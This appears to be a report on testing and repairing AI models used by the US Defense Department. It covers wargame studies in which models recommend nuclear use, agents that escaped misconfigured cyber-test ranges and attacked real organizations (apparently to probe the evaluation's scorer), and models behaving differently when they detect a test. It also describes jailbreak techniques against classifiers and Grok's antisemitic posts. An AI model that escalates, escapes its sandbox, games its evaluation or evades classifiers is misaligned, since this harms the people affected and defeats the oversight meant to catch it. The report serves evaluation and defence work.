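Touchent's results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show how much wording can matter. In a scenario where its side was already winning, the model launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 runs in Japanese. Adding an order to think and write only in English raised the rate to 93%. With the same English prompt but an order to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. A tester who tried only one of these versions could have reported a launch rate as low as 0% or as high as 93%.

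Models can give different answers to the same question, even when the wording is identical. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the countries and added sentences, and asked each resulting question five times. The questions were multiple choice and did not build on earlier turns, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of a single change. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions about escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea, and sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of these choices for three models. Because answers vary between runs, testers cannot judge a repair from a single rerun. If a model recommends a strike in 40% of runs, one rerun after a repair has a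 60% chance of showing no strike, even if the repair did nothing.

Rates of nuclear use also depend on whether a study counts single answers or whole games. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, but still in only 1.9% of its answers about escalation. Payne's models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, but each game contained about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If every decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of such games would include it. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as different models, the goals in the prompts, and opponents who escalate in return.

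Rivera and colleagues had answered part of this criticism in advance. They wrote that their prompts probably affected the results, which readers should not treat as a general forecast. But they expected armed forces to give their models goals and historical background too, so a test without goals might be less realistic. This is a good reply, but it means that the results apply to a model together with its instructions. A unit that writes new instructions for an agent on GenAI.mil would therefore need a new test.

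*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), by two specialists in nuclear wargaming, attributes the escalation to the models' training texts rather than to the goals in the prompt. Public writing on nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve, and governments try to deter enemies by exaggerating their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Private doubts are seldom published, and comparatively little is written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. If the goals in the prompt cause the escalation, a headquarters can rewrite them itself, but if the training texts do, the vendor has to retrain the model.

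Panda and Reddie also object to calling these experiments wargames, because a wargame is a way to study human judgment and a contest between models yields data only about models. League and Dawson reply that people and AI may make future decisions together, which makes the AI's behaviour a proper subject of study. For someone testing a model, the dispute is mostly about a name, since the tester wants data about models. It matters more to a planner who hopes to use such a game to learn what a foreign leader would do.

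### Exercises with military users

The Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office runs the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series in which military users try commercial models. In Clark, *DOD's Chief AI Officer Launches Rapid Capability Cell, Frontier AI Pilots*, the Department's news service described a plan from late 2024. Staff at the combatant commands, the Department's senior operational headquarters, would test the most advanced models and give the developers feedback in real time. A new unit, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, would invest in these experiments and in separate test areas on government networks, and would oversee four pilots, two on warfighting and two on management.

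According to the public record, a channel for user feedback was planned, but the Department does not appear to have published what the users told the developers or whether any vendor changed a model because of it.

Users' immediate feedback helps identify slow answers, clumsy menus and wrongful refusals, because users notice these at once. They are much less likely to notice a convincing error, such as a supply route that crosses a bridge the model invented. Evaluators can see the mistake because they have the exercise's true map, so the vendor needs their record as well as the users' opinions.

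Exercises are also difficult to repeat. A wargame between models can run hundreds of times in a few hours, but a headquarters can spare its staff for perhaps a few days a year. A vendor may well have replaced the model before the next exercise, which makes it hard to tell whether a better result comes from the new version, a different scenario or more experienced users.

### Technical ranges and the incidents of 2026

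A technical range is safe only if the model cannot leave it. Tests of cyber skills give a model working attack tools, and some also need a connection for downloading software, so one wrong setting can let the model reach real computers.

At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during wrongly configured evaluations, the earliest of them in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Also in July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

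Both companies first responded by pausing some work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. Less is public about lasting changes to how they build and check their ranges. The headline of *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes the measures under discussion in August as secret. Containment was still imperfect in September, when an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported.

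An air-gapped network would prevent a model from escaping to the internet, but a test range inside a classified network shares that network with other sensitive systems. Before a test, engineers can run an ordinary program that tries to reach every system outside the range, and cancel the test if it reaches any of them. They also need an alarm that stops the model during the test, because a capable model may find a route that the program missed.

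### From simulated to real behaviour

Suppose a model advises a military staff through 300 simulated crises and never recommends an unjustified attack. An official can conclude that it would also avoid such recommendations at a real headquarters only by assuming that the scenarios resemble the mission, that the model behaves the same whether or not it detects that it is being tested, that real users would treat it as the simulated users did, and that 300 runs are enough to reveal a rare failure.

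A simulated nuclear crisis between two invented powers has little in common with most present uses, since officers mainly ask GenAI.mil for summaries, drafts and analysis. The resemblance is closer when a staff asks for several courses of action to compare, which is one reason Jensen and colleagues gave their models fixed options. Military officers reviewed a subset of the scenarios and judged all of those valid. But a valid scenario can still lack details that would change a model's answer, such as a treaty or an ally's objections. Testers can learn how much these omissions matter by adding the details one at a time.

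In a set of Napoleonic wargames, League and Dawson found that France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The models seem to have repeated history instead of responding to the situation. A scenario that closely copies a past crisis may therefore test a model's memory rather than its ability to handle the next crisis, which will probably be different.

The assumption about recognizing tests concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Touchent's 2026 experiment offers some indirect evidence. When he asked outright whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, Claude Sonnet in particular. When he presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine models took part. The label "game" therefore made them less cautious. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack provides evidence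 from a technical range. METR concluded that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, so they were apparently acting on the knowledge that they were being scored.

A model could also look safer than it is if it behaves carefully only when it detects a test. The direction of the error is therefore hard to predict. Telling the model that everything is real does not help much. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real consequences and never mentioned a simulation, but the models may have inferred one from nation names like Red and Purple. Lamparth and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved no differently when the instructions stressed that the players were only role-playing. However, both versions of the instructions described a wargame, and the models are several generations old.

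A better check is to run the same task in two forms, one with obvious signs of a test, such as invented countries and a numbered list of moves, and one with realistic names, documents and delays. If the model behaves differently, those signs are affecting the result. If it behaves the same, that is some reassurance, though the realistic form may still contain clues that the model picks up and the testers miss. Where the law and the contract allow it, testers can also compare the model's behaviour in both forms with records of real use.

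Most wargames don't test the assumption about users, because no person decides whether to follow the model's advice. A cautious commander might reject a reckless plan that a hurried one might approve without reading. Human players are also an imperfect guide to real decisions. League and Dawson point out that games push people to act when a real leader might prefer to wait.

In September 2026 DARPA invited proposals for a testbed in which agents built on at least ten language models would trade in an artificial market, respond to a stream of news, and be free to cooperate or deceive. At least one agent would simulate a human user, so that testers could see whether an AI system encourages harmful behaviour in people. The testbed must work from a system's inputs and outputs alone, which would let the government test a vendor's model without access to its inner workings. DARPA chose markets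 because researchers have long studied how people behave in them, which provides a human baseline that nobody has for nuclear war. The project has no results yet, and agents that simulate traders well may not simulate intelligence analysts well.

As with red-team attempts, a limited number of runs can easily miss a rare failure. GPT-4 took no nuclear action in its 30 runs of the eight-nation experiment, but its true rate could still be almost one run in ten. Testers need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000. That many runs is feasible for a short scenario, but may not be for long games with several models, and certainly is not for an exercise with real staff. Testers can instead make dangerous moments more frequent, for example by starting every run just after an accidental missile launch. This would show how the model reacts, but testers would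 still have to estimate separately how often such moments would arise.

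## How a deployed model is tightened

When a red team, a simulation or a real incident exposes a failure in a deployed model, engineers have to repair it without disrupting the work that depends on the model. They reproduce the failure, look for its cause, choose a repair, test the repaired model and release it. On a defence network, an official may then have to reauthorize the changed system.

### From a report to a new release

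Suppose an intelligence analyst wants a profile of his neighbour, which the law forbids him to compile. The AI assistant at his headquarters refuses when he asks for one directly, but it answers when he asks separately for the neighbour's address, car and usual movements. A week later, a colleague reviewing the logs notices what he did.

She saves the transcript, the model version, the standing instructions and the list of connected databases, because a change in any of them could alter the answers. An engineer then puts the same questions to a copy of the system many times. If the assistant produces the profile in 12 of 40 runs, the engineer can use that rate as a baseline for judging the repair. If it never does, the copy probably differs from the system the analyst used.

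The engineer changes one component at a time to find the cause. The model may respond to each question separately and miss the pattern, or the filter may read only the latest message. The contractor may have installed the filter incorrectly. The analyst may have had access to a database he did not need for his job.

When a classifier seems to have failed, the fault may lie elsewhere in the system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Anthropic in which one participant seemed to have found a way past the company's classifiers on every question. The classifier had flagged the harmful text. Retraining it would not have helped, because an error in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) after the classifier flagged it.

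After the repair, engineers rerun the analyst's questions, try variations and check that the assistant still answers legitimate requests. These checks expose a repair that plainly failed, but they are not enough to prove that one succeeded. Engineers can then run a new filter in "shadow" mode, scoring real traffic without blocking anything, which reveals many wrongful refusals before they affect users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic doing this for a month from 1 December 2025.

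The last step is authorization. A new filter setting probably needs only a short review, while a new model needs much more. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department of Defense and its cloud providers tested every new Claude model, and Anthropic neither performed nor supervised the tests.

### The possible repairs

An administrator can close the analyst's account within minutes. This stops one person, but others can still exploit the weakness. Closing an account can also lock out an innocent user, such as an officer who reworded a legitimate question after the model wrongly refused it.

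The headquarters can narrow the assistant's access to tools and data within hours or days, usually without the vendor's help. If the headquarters disconnects the database of Americans' movements, no prompt can get those records from the assistant. But analysts with a legitimate need for the database also lose access, so it may be better to tie access to a user's role or to an open case. Narrowing access does not affect dangerous knowledge that the model acquired in training.

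Most products place standing instructions before the user's text, and someone can rewrite these in an afternoon. A new instruction not to combine personal details about Americans would reach every user of that product, but perhaps not the agents that units have configured themselves. Instructions are a weak barrier because a persistent user can often get a model to stop following them. They can also make the assistant wrongly refuse legitimate requests, such as summarizing a report about an American held hostage abroad.

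Engineers can change the setting of an existing classifier within hours. A new classifier takes longer because it needs examples of forbidden and permitted exchanges. Both methods apply to all traffic that passes through the classifier and leave the main model unchanged. The drawbacks are extra computing, possible delays and false alarms.

Further training of the main model is usually the slowest repair, because the vendor has to collect examples, train the model and repeat its tests. It also has the widest effect, because every copy of the new version has the new behaviour, including copies on networks where nobody runs a filter. But training can also change other behaviour unintentionally, so a model that learns to refuse an analyst without the proper authority may also refuse a colleague who has it. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, trained-in restrictions may also carry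 a legal risk.

Sharma and colleagues compared training with classifiers on a sample of prompts from their red-team programme. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to about 14%. A classifier on the inputs reduced it to 2%, and adding a second classifier on the outputs reduced it to 0.5%. The comparison favours classifiers, but it does not show how well further training can repair a model, because nobody had retrained the model on the kinds of prompt that had succeeded.

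A headquarters would probably combine several repairs. It could close the account and disconnect the database on the first day, change the classifier within the week, and ask the vendor to deal with the pattern in the next model.

### Moving a classifier's threshold

A classifier typically gives each exchange a score, for example between 0 and 1, and blocks the exchange if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold stops more misuse but also blocks more legitimate exchanges. The table uses invented numbers for a day with 100,000 requests, 100 of them forbidden.

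| Threshold | Forbidden requests blocked | Forbidden requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 45% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 400 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 92 | 8 | 2,000 | 96% |
| 0.3 | 98 | 2 | 9,000 | 99% |

Each further cut to the threshold blocks more legitimate requests for every forbidden one it stops. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 stops 20 more forbidden requests and blocks 350 more legitimate ones, a ratio of about 18 to 1. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 stops only 6 more forbidden requests and blocks another 7,000 legitimate ones, a ratio of nearly 1,200 to 1.

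The best threshold depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A headquarters might accept thousands of wrongful refusals to stop one set of instructions for a nerve agent, but not to stop one unauthorized address search. It could also send flagged exchanges to human reviewers instead of blocking them. At a threshold of 0.5, reviewers would receive 2,092 exchanges a day. At five minutes each, that is about 174 hours of work a day, which would require 22 full-time reviewers.

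Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, engineers need a better classifier, such as one trained on more examples or given more of the conversation as input.

Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms, then picked the combination of thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. On one public collection of multi-turn conversations, for example, the classifiers could raise the rate of wrongful refusals by no more than half a percentage point. A defence customer could use the same procedure with its own limits, but it would need a sample of its own legitimate requests. Public conversations contain few questions about minefields or nerve-agent antidotes, so a threshold that suits the public could cause many wrongful refusals in an army medical unit.

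### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from using Claude to obtain information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to write many example exchanges, and engineers train the classifiers on them. When a new danger appears, the engineers can add a rule and generate new examples. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway.

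The company first tested a strict prototype with outsiders. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a real product.

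Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it blocked more than 95% of attacks of types absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by about 19, or 0.38 percentage points. It also increased the computation needed by 23.7%.

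The two sets of results do not support a single combined claim because they come from different versions. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but was unusable. The practical version faced only automated tests and covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider subject, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. False alarms were also more common on chemistry questions, which would affect a unit that defends against chemical weapons more than it would affect the general public.

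Anthropic tested the older design further and found that attackers could scatter a forbidden request through a long, harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer. The output classifier read answers without the questions, so a disguised answer could look harmless. For the 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question.

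The disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions when asked normally, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore receive worse information. But the large difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the design it replaced. To reduce this, the researchers added a lighter classifier that reads every exchange first and passes on only the suspicious ones. They later replaced the lighter classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the main model already produces as it writes. The probe adds almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The table gives the published results. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack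 that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
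| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the fall in cost. The paper also contrasts the final version's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but this overstates the improvement. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals over an unprotected model, measured in a small sample on a different version of Claude. In the paper's own comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

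The gain in security is likely but less certain than the table suggests. If the final version were no better than the older design, testers would still find at most one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The evidence for reading questions and answers together is stronger, because all three newer systems do this. Testers found 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on those systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older design. However, the researchers changed the questions and the payments between some rounds, and the systems protected different versions of Claude.

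The probe reads the internal numbers of one particular model, so the vendor will almost certainly have to train and test a new probe if it replaces that model.

None of these results concern surveillance or other misuse by authorized military users. Engineers could write rules on those subjects and train a classifier in the same way, but it would also need reliable information about who is asking.

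### Joint testing with governments

A vendor cannot easily test for dangerous nuclear knowledge by itself, because the government classifies much of the information needed to do so. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of warning signs that distinguish talk about building weapons from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic's staff.

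Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of test prompts, some worrying and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic made changes based on the NNSA's comments, and the two repeated the process. Using invented prompts let the NNSA protect its secrets and Anthropic protect its users' conversations.

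In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since every error was a miss, these figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were worrying. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so probably only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 9% chance of labelling 80 of them without an error.

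The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on part of Claude's real traffic. While nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running. Anthropic has not published a false-alarm rate for real traffic or the cost of running the classifier.

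The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, two government bodies that test advanced models, have also red-teamed Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues thank them for testing "various versions", so both agencies apparently took part while the design was changing. The paper does not attribute any particular finding or repair to them.

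The paper describes one cycle involving outside experts, whom it does not name. Testers in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Anthropic then built the final version, which includes the probe, and paid testers attacked it for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but the paper does not report whether the same experts attacked the final version. That would have been a harder test, because they had already succeeded where the paid testers failed.

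### What the vendor can see and change

A vendor can repair only the parts of a deployment it can access. A deployment can be both cloud-hosted and air-gapped, because a cloud provider can run a data centre with no connection to the public internet. What the vendor can repair therefore depends mainly on who operates the software around the model.

OpenAI says it operates this software itself under its agreement with the Department, and that this lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". Cleared researchers are also meant to help improve the systems over time. If a new kind of misuse got past a classifier, OpenAI could in principle notice the pattern and adjust the threshold without changing the main model.

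It is unclear how fast this would work on a classified network. OpenAI does not specify how many cleared staff it has there or which records they may read. The White House's rule on material modifications could also delay a repair.

Anthropic had far less control over Claude on the Department's systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted sworn evidence that the company's only role was to provide the model to the Department or its main contractor. After that, Anthropic could not see users' prompts, and could not access, alter or shut down the model. A deployed model does not change through use. Anthropic also could not patch Claude like ordinary software, and would have had to train a new model to replace it.

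Anthropic's Ramasamy stated in a declaration that any update would need the Pentagon's explicit approval and that the Pentagon would have to take action itself to install it, according to AIChief. In April 2026 the company told the federal appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch", Axios' *Anthropic* reports.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making these statements. But according to S&P Global, the government conceded at a hearing in March that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update a model on Pentagon systems without consent, though it said an audit was under way.

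Running a model on an air-gapped network that the vendor cannot enter protects a commander from interference, but it also prevents the vendor from repairing the model quickly. Suppose an analyst uses such a model to look into his neighbour. The headquarters can close his account, disconnect the database and rewrite the model's instructions on its own. If the model itself needs to change, the headquarters has to inform the vendor, wait for a new version, test it, authorize it and install it, and every user still has the old model until then.

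Without usage records, the vendor also learns of a failure only if the customer reports it. The California court noted that, apart from the dispute over restrictions, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. This may mean Claude worked well, but it is weak evidence about misuse, because a user who has persuaded a model to break the rules has no reason to report it.

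Users are much more likely to complain when a model wrongly refuses a request than when it wrongly allows one, as the resolution of the CDC's problem suggests. A vendor that relies on complaints could therefore loosen its safeguards in good faith and never learn that misuse had increased.

The customer can correct this bias by sending the vendor information about misuse as well as complaints. The Department could have used Claude Gov's risk scores to report how many prompts scored highly each month, without revealing their text. But the vendor could not tell from a count what went wrong, and the transcripts may be too secret to share. If so, the customer could do what the NNSA did and give the vendor a list of warning signs and invented examples that reproduce the failure without the classified details.

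## Showing that a model has improved against earlier misuse

After a repair, a testable claim of improvement would be that version B, as deployed, allows less of misuse M by people now attempting it than version A did. The vendor will probably say instead that the new version is safer, which is too vague to test.

"As deployed" refers to the system that users reach on their own network, including its filters, standing instructions and databases. A copy in the vendor's laboratory may behave differently. The definition of "misuse M" has to specify a rule and the conduct that breaks it. For the analyst who wanted a profile of his neighbour, M could be that one profile, or any profile of an American that the law forbids him to compile. A repair might stop that one profile but hardly affect the others. "People who now try" includes those who have heard about the repair or noticed that their old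 method no longer works.

Anyone claiming that a model is misused less should say how they measured it, such as by the success rate per attempt, the hours of work before the first success, or the number of forbidden profiles per month. A repair can improve one of these measures without improving the others. For example, a filter that blocks most attempts but never locks an account will lower the success rate, but it may barely delay someone who keeps trying.

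### Six premises

The claim rests on six premises, and a sceptic can attack each of them.

Testers must be able to reproduce M on version A. If the analyst's questions never produce a profile on the test copy of version A, their failure to produce one on the new version is not evidence that the model has improved. The best way to meet this requirement is to keep a copy of version A, with its settings and connected data, on which the questions succeed at a known rate, such as the 12 runs in 40 from the earlier example. Vendors withdraw old models, so the headquarters has to secure that copy before the repair.

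The test set must also represent M. Engineers tend to write variations on the reported case, while other users may want different targets, write in other languages or upload files. Suppose a repair cuts the success rate from 30% to 2% for typed questions but leaves it at 30% for uploaded files. If half of real attempts use files, the overall rate falls only to 16%. To justify a test set, its builders need to document where the cases came from, with sources that preferably include logs, past incidents and analysts who know the work. They should also report the results for each kind of case.

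Then there is the cause of the change. The vendor may have replaced the model in the same week that the headquarters disconnected a database and closed the analyst's account. Version B can be better whatever the reason, but the reason determines whether the improvement will last. Testers can find it by combining old and new components, as in this invented example, which shows the success rate of the same forbidden requests:

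| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 8% |
| New model | 28% | 7% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the filter, so a unit that installed the new model without it would be almost as exposed to misuse as before.

The deployed system may also differ from the tested one. A contractor can leave out a filter, set a different threshold or compress the model to fit smaller hardware. Engineers can calculate a fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and check that the tested and installed copies match. The fingerprint doesn't cover the instructions and thresholds around the model, so engineers have to compare those separately. They then have to rerun a sample of the tests on the live network, using records of invented people. Even an identical system may behave differently in real use if the model can detect when it is being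 tested.

A simple before-and-after comparison assumes that attackers do not adapt. This is unrealistic, because anyone who succeeded in misusing the earlier version has a reason to look for another way once it is repaired. Only a test in which the attackers know about the repair can show whether it works against attackers who adapt.

Finally, the new version must still do the legitimate work that the earlier version did. To test this, testers need legitimate requests that closely resemble the forbidden ones, such as an authorized background check. They should check the quality of the answers as well as count refusals, because a refusal count misses answers that are too vague to be useful.

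### How many attempts are enough

Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts on version B and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. If no attempt succeeds, the upper bound is about 6% after 50 attempts, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000.

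When some attempts succeed on both versions, testers need the uncertainty of the difference. The standard error of the difference between two success rates, *p*A and *p*B, with *n* attempts on each version, is approximately

√[*p*A(1 − *p*A)/*n* + *p*B(1 − *p*B)/*n*]

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference. The table shows the interval for a fall in the success rate from 20% to 8%, in both a small test and a large one.

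| Attempts on each version | Successes on A | Successes on B | Gain | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 4 | 12 points | −1 to 25 points |
| 500 | 100 | 40 | 12 points | 8 to 16 points |

The small test's results are compatible with a large improvement, a trivial one or a slight deterioration. A vendor could accurately report "a 60% reduction in successful attacks" from them without having shown that the new version is better.

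Testers can also calculate in advance how many attempts they need. For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from *p*A to *p*B at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly 7.84 × [*p*A(1 − *p*A) + *p*B(1 − *p*B)] / (*p*A − *p*B)² attempts. Detecting the same proportional fall takes more attempts when the starting rate is lower. A fall from 5% to 1% requires about 280 attempts per version, and a fall from 1% to 0.2% about 1,460.

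A real improvement per attempt may still add little protection against someone who keeps trying. In the earlier table of repeated attempts, cutting the success rate from 5% to 1% lowers the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries only from 99% to 63%. To lower that chance to about 10%, either the vendor would have to cut the success rate to about 0.1%, or the headquarters could accept the 1% rate and lock the account after ten tries, which is probably much cheaper.

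### Selecting only the successes

Testing a repair by rerunning only the prompts that succeeded on the old version produces an apparent improvement even if nobody has repaired anything. Suppose each of 50 prompts succeeds 20% of the time, purely at random. Testers run each prompt once, 10 succeed, and they keep those 10. If they rerun those 10 on the unchanged model, they can expect only 2 successes, and a company could then honestly report that eight of the ten attacks no longer work.

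To avoid this error, testers rerun the chosen prompts on version B and the stored copy of version A at the same time, and compare only the new runs. OpenAI did not describe such a control when it reran requests from the GAO's covert tests on a newer model.

### Related prompts

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent, but testers often write one prompt and then make many variations by changing a name or a few words. If the original succeeds, the variations probably will too, so each adds less information than an unrelated prompt would.

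Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how closely the results within a family agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Suppose the 500 attempts consist of 50 families of 10 prompts, with ρ at 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 500 attempts carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. The interval around the 12-point gain widens from 8–16 points to about 2–22. If none of the 500 had succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 3.3% instead of 0.6%. If ρ were 1, testers would learn no more from the 500 attempts than from 50.

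Running the same prompts on both versions can recover some precision. Suppose there are 50 prompts from 50 different families, of which 10 succeed on version A and 4 on version B. If those 4 are all among the original 10, then six prompts stopped working and none started. When six results change, two equally resistant versions would have all six change in the same direction only about 3% of the time. But the same totals could also come from seven prompts that stopped working and one that started. When eight results change, equally resistant versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. Testers should therefore publish the result for each prompt, or at least each family, as well as the totals.

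### Counting incidents

Officials may prefer to count real cases of misuse because these involve real users on the deployed system, but the count also depends on how much misuse investigators detect. Suppose a repair cuts forbidden profiles from 100 a month to 50, while better log reviews raise the share that investigators detect from 20% to 60%. Recorded cases would rise from 20 to 30 a month even though the repair had halved the misuse.

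The opposite mistake, concluding that a model has improved when misuse has risen, is more dangerous. Recorded cases would fall from 20 to 10 if misuse doubled from 100 cases to 200 while detection fell from 20% to 5%, perhaps because the model had moved to a network where nobody reads the risk scores.

A headquarters can estimate its detection rate by staging cases of misuse without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers catch 30 of 50 staged cases, the rate is about 60%, so 30 recorded real cases would suggest about 50 real cases in total. This estimate is rough because, with only 50 staged cases, the detection rate could be between about 46% and 74%, which puts the true total between about 41 and 65. The estimated total will also be too low if the staged cases were easier to spot than real ones.

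Generative AI use in the Department of Defense has also grown so steeply that the number of recorded incidents could rise even as the rate per request falls. Incident records are still useful, because a single confirmed case proves that version B still permits M, and its details may reveal a form of misuse that no tester had thought of.

### Regression tests and adaptive testing

A regression test is a stored test of a past failure that testers rerun on every new version. For the analyst's case, it would consist of his original questions, the settings at the time and a rule for grading the answers. Once built, it is easy to rerun. It is especially good at catching later changes that undo a repair, for example when an engineer relaxes a filter to reduce wrongful refusals and the old profile reappears.

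If version B fails a regression test, the repair has not worked or has stopped working. Passing is much weaker evidence that the repair works, because the engineers knew the test questions when they made it and may have built a safeguard that detects those questions and little else.

In adaptive testing, the attacker knows about the new defence and adapts to it. If the repaired assistant now looks for a pattern across a whole conversation, an adaptive tester looks for what that check misses. She sees which attempts fail, revises them and keeps going until she succeeds or runs out of time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) both report that defences generally let through far more attacks in adaptive tests than in fixed ones.

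The testers' skill, time and tools should match the threat model, because a defence that fails against researchers with weeks of computing time may still stop a disgruntled analyst with a few free evenings. The testers' report should also state how much effort each success took. If they needed 20 minutes to get the first forbidden profile from version A and 15 hours from version B, that is a substantial improvement against the analyst but a minor one against a foreign intelligence service.

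Vendors need both adaptive testing and regression testing. Adaptive testing finds new failures, and each one can become a regression test for later versions. A vendor that runs only regression tests can show that it has not repeated its known mistakes, but it cannot claim much about how well the model resists new attempts at misuse.

### Grok's posts of July 2025

Grok is a useful test case for these premises because its failures were public, xAI described its fixes, and the Department then offered the model to its staff.

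On 8 July 2025 the Grok account on X, Elon Musk's social network, spent hours praising Hitler, endorsed antisemitic conspiracy theories and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Jewish Insider. It also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's house and assaulting him. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that some of the Nazi references came without prompting. Much of this was therefore dangerous behaviour by the model rather than misuse by its users, but proving that it had been fixed would require the same evidence as proving that misuse had been.

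xAI paused the account's replies that evening. It later apologized and said that it had removed the code responsible. In August its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, gave a fuller explanation to members of the House of Representatives who had complained. She wrote that an unintended update the day before the posts had reactivated old instructions, which told the bot to mirror users' tone and not to worry about offending people. The underlying model had not changed, she said, and other services that relied on it were unaffected. xAI had deleted the instructions, added tests before release and published data about the bot.

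xAI could test this explanation by running a stored copy of that version on the same posts, with and without the old instructions. If the offensive replies appeared only with the old instructions, that would strongly support Lim's explanation. The published account of her letter does not mention such a test.

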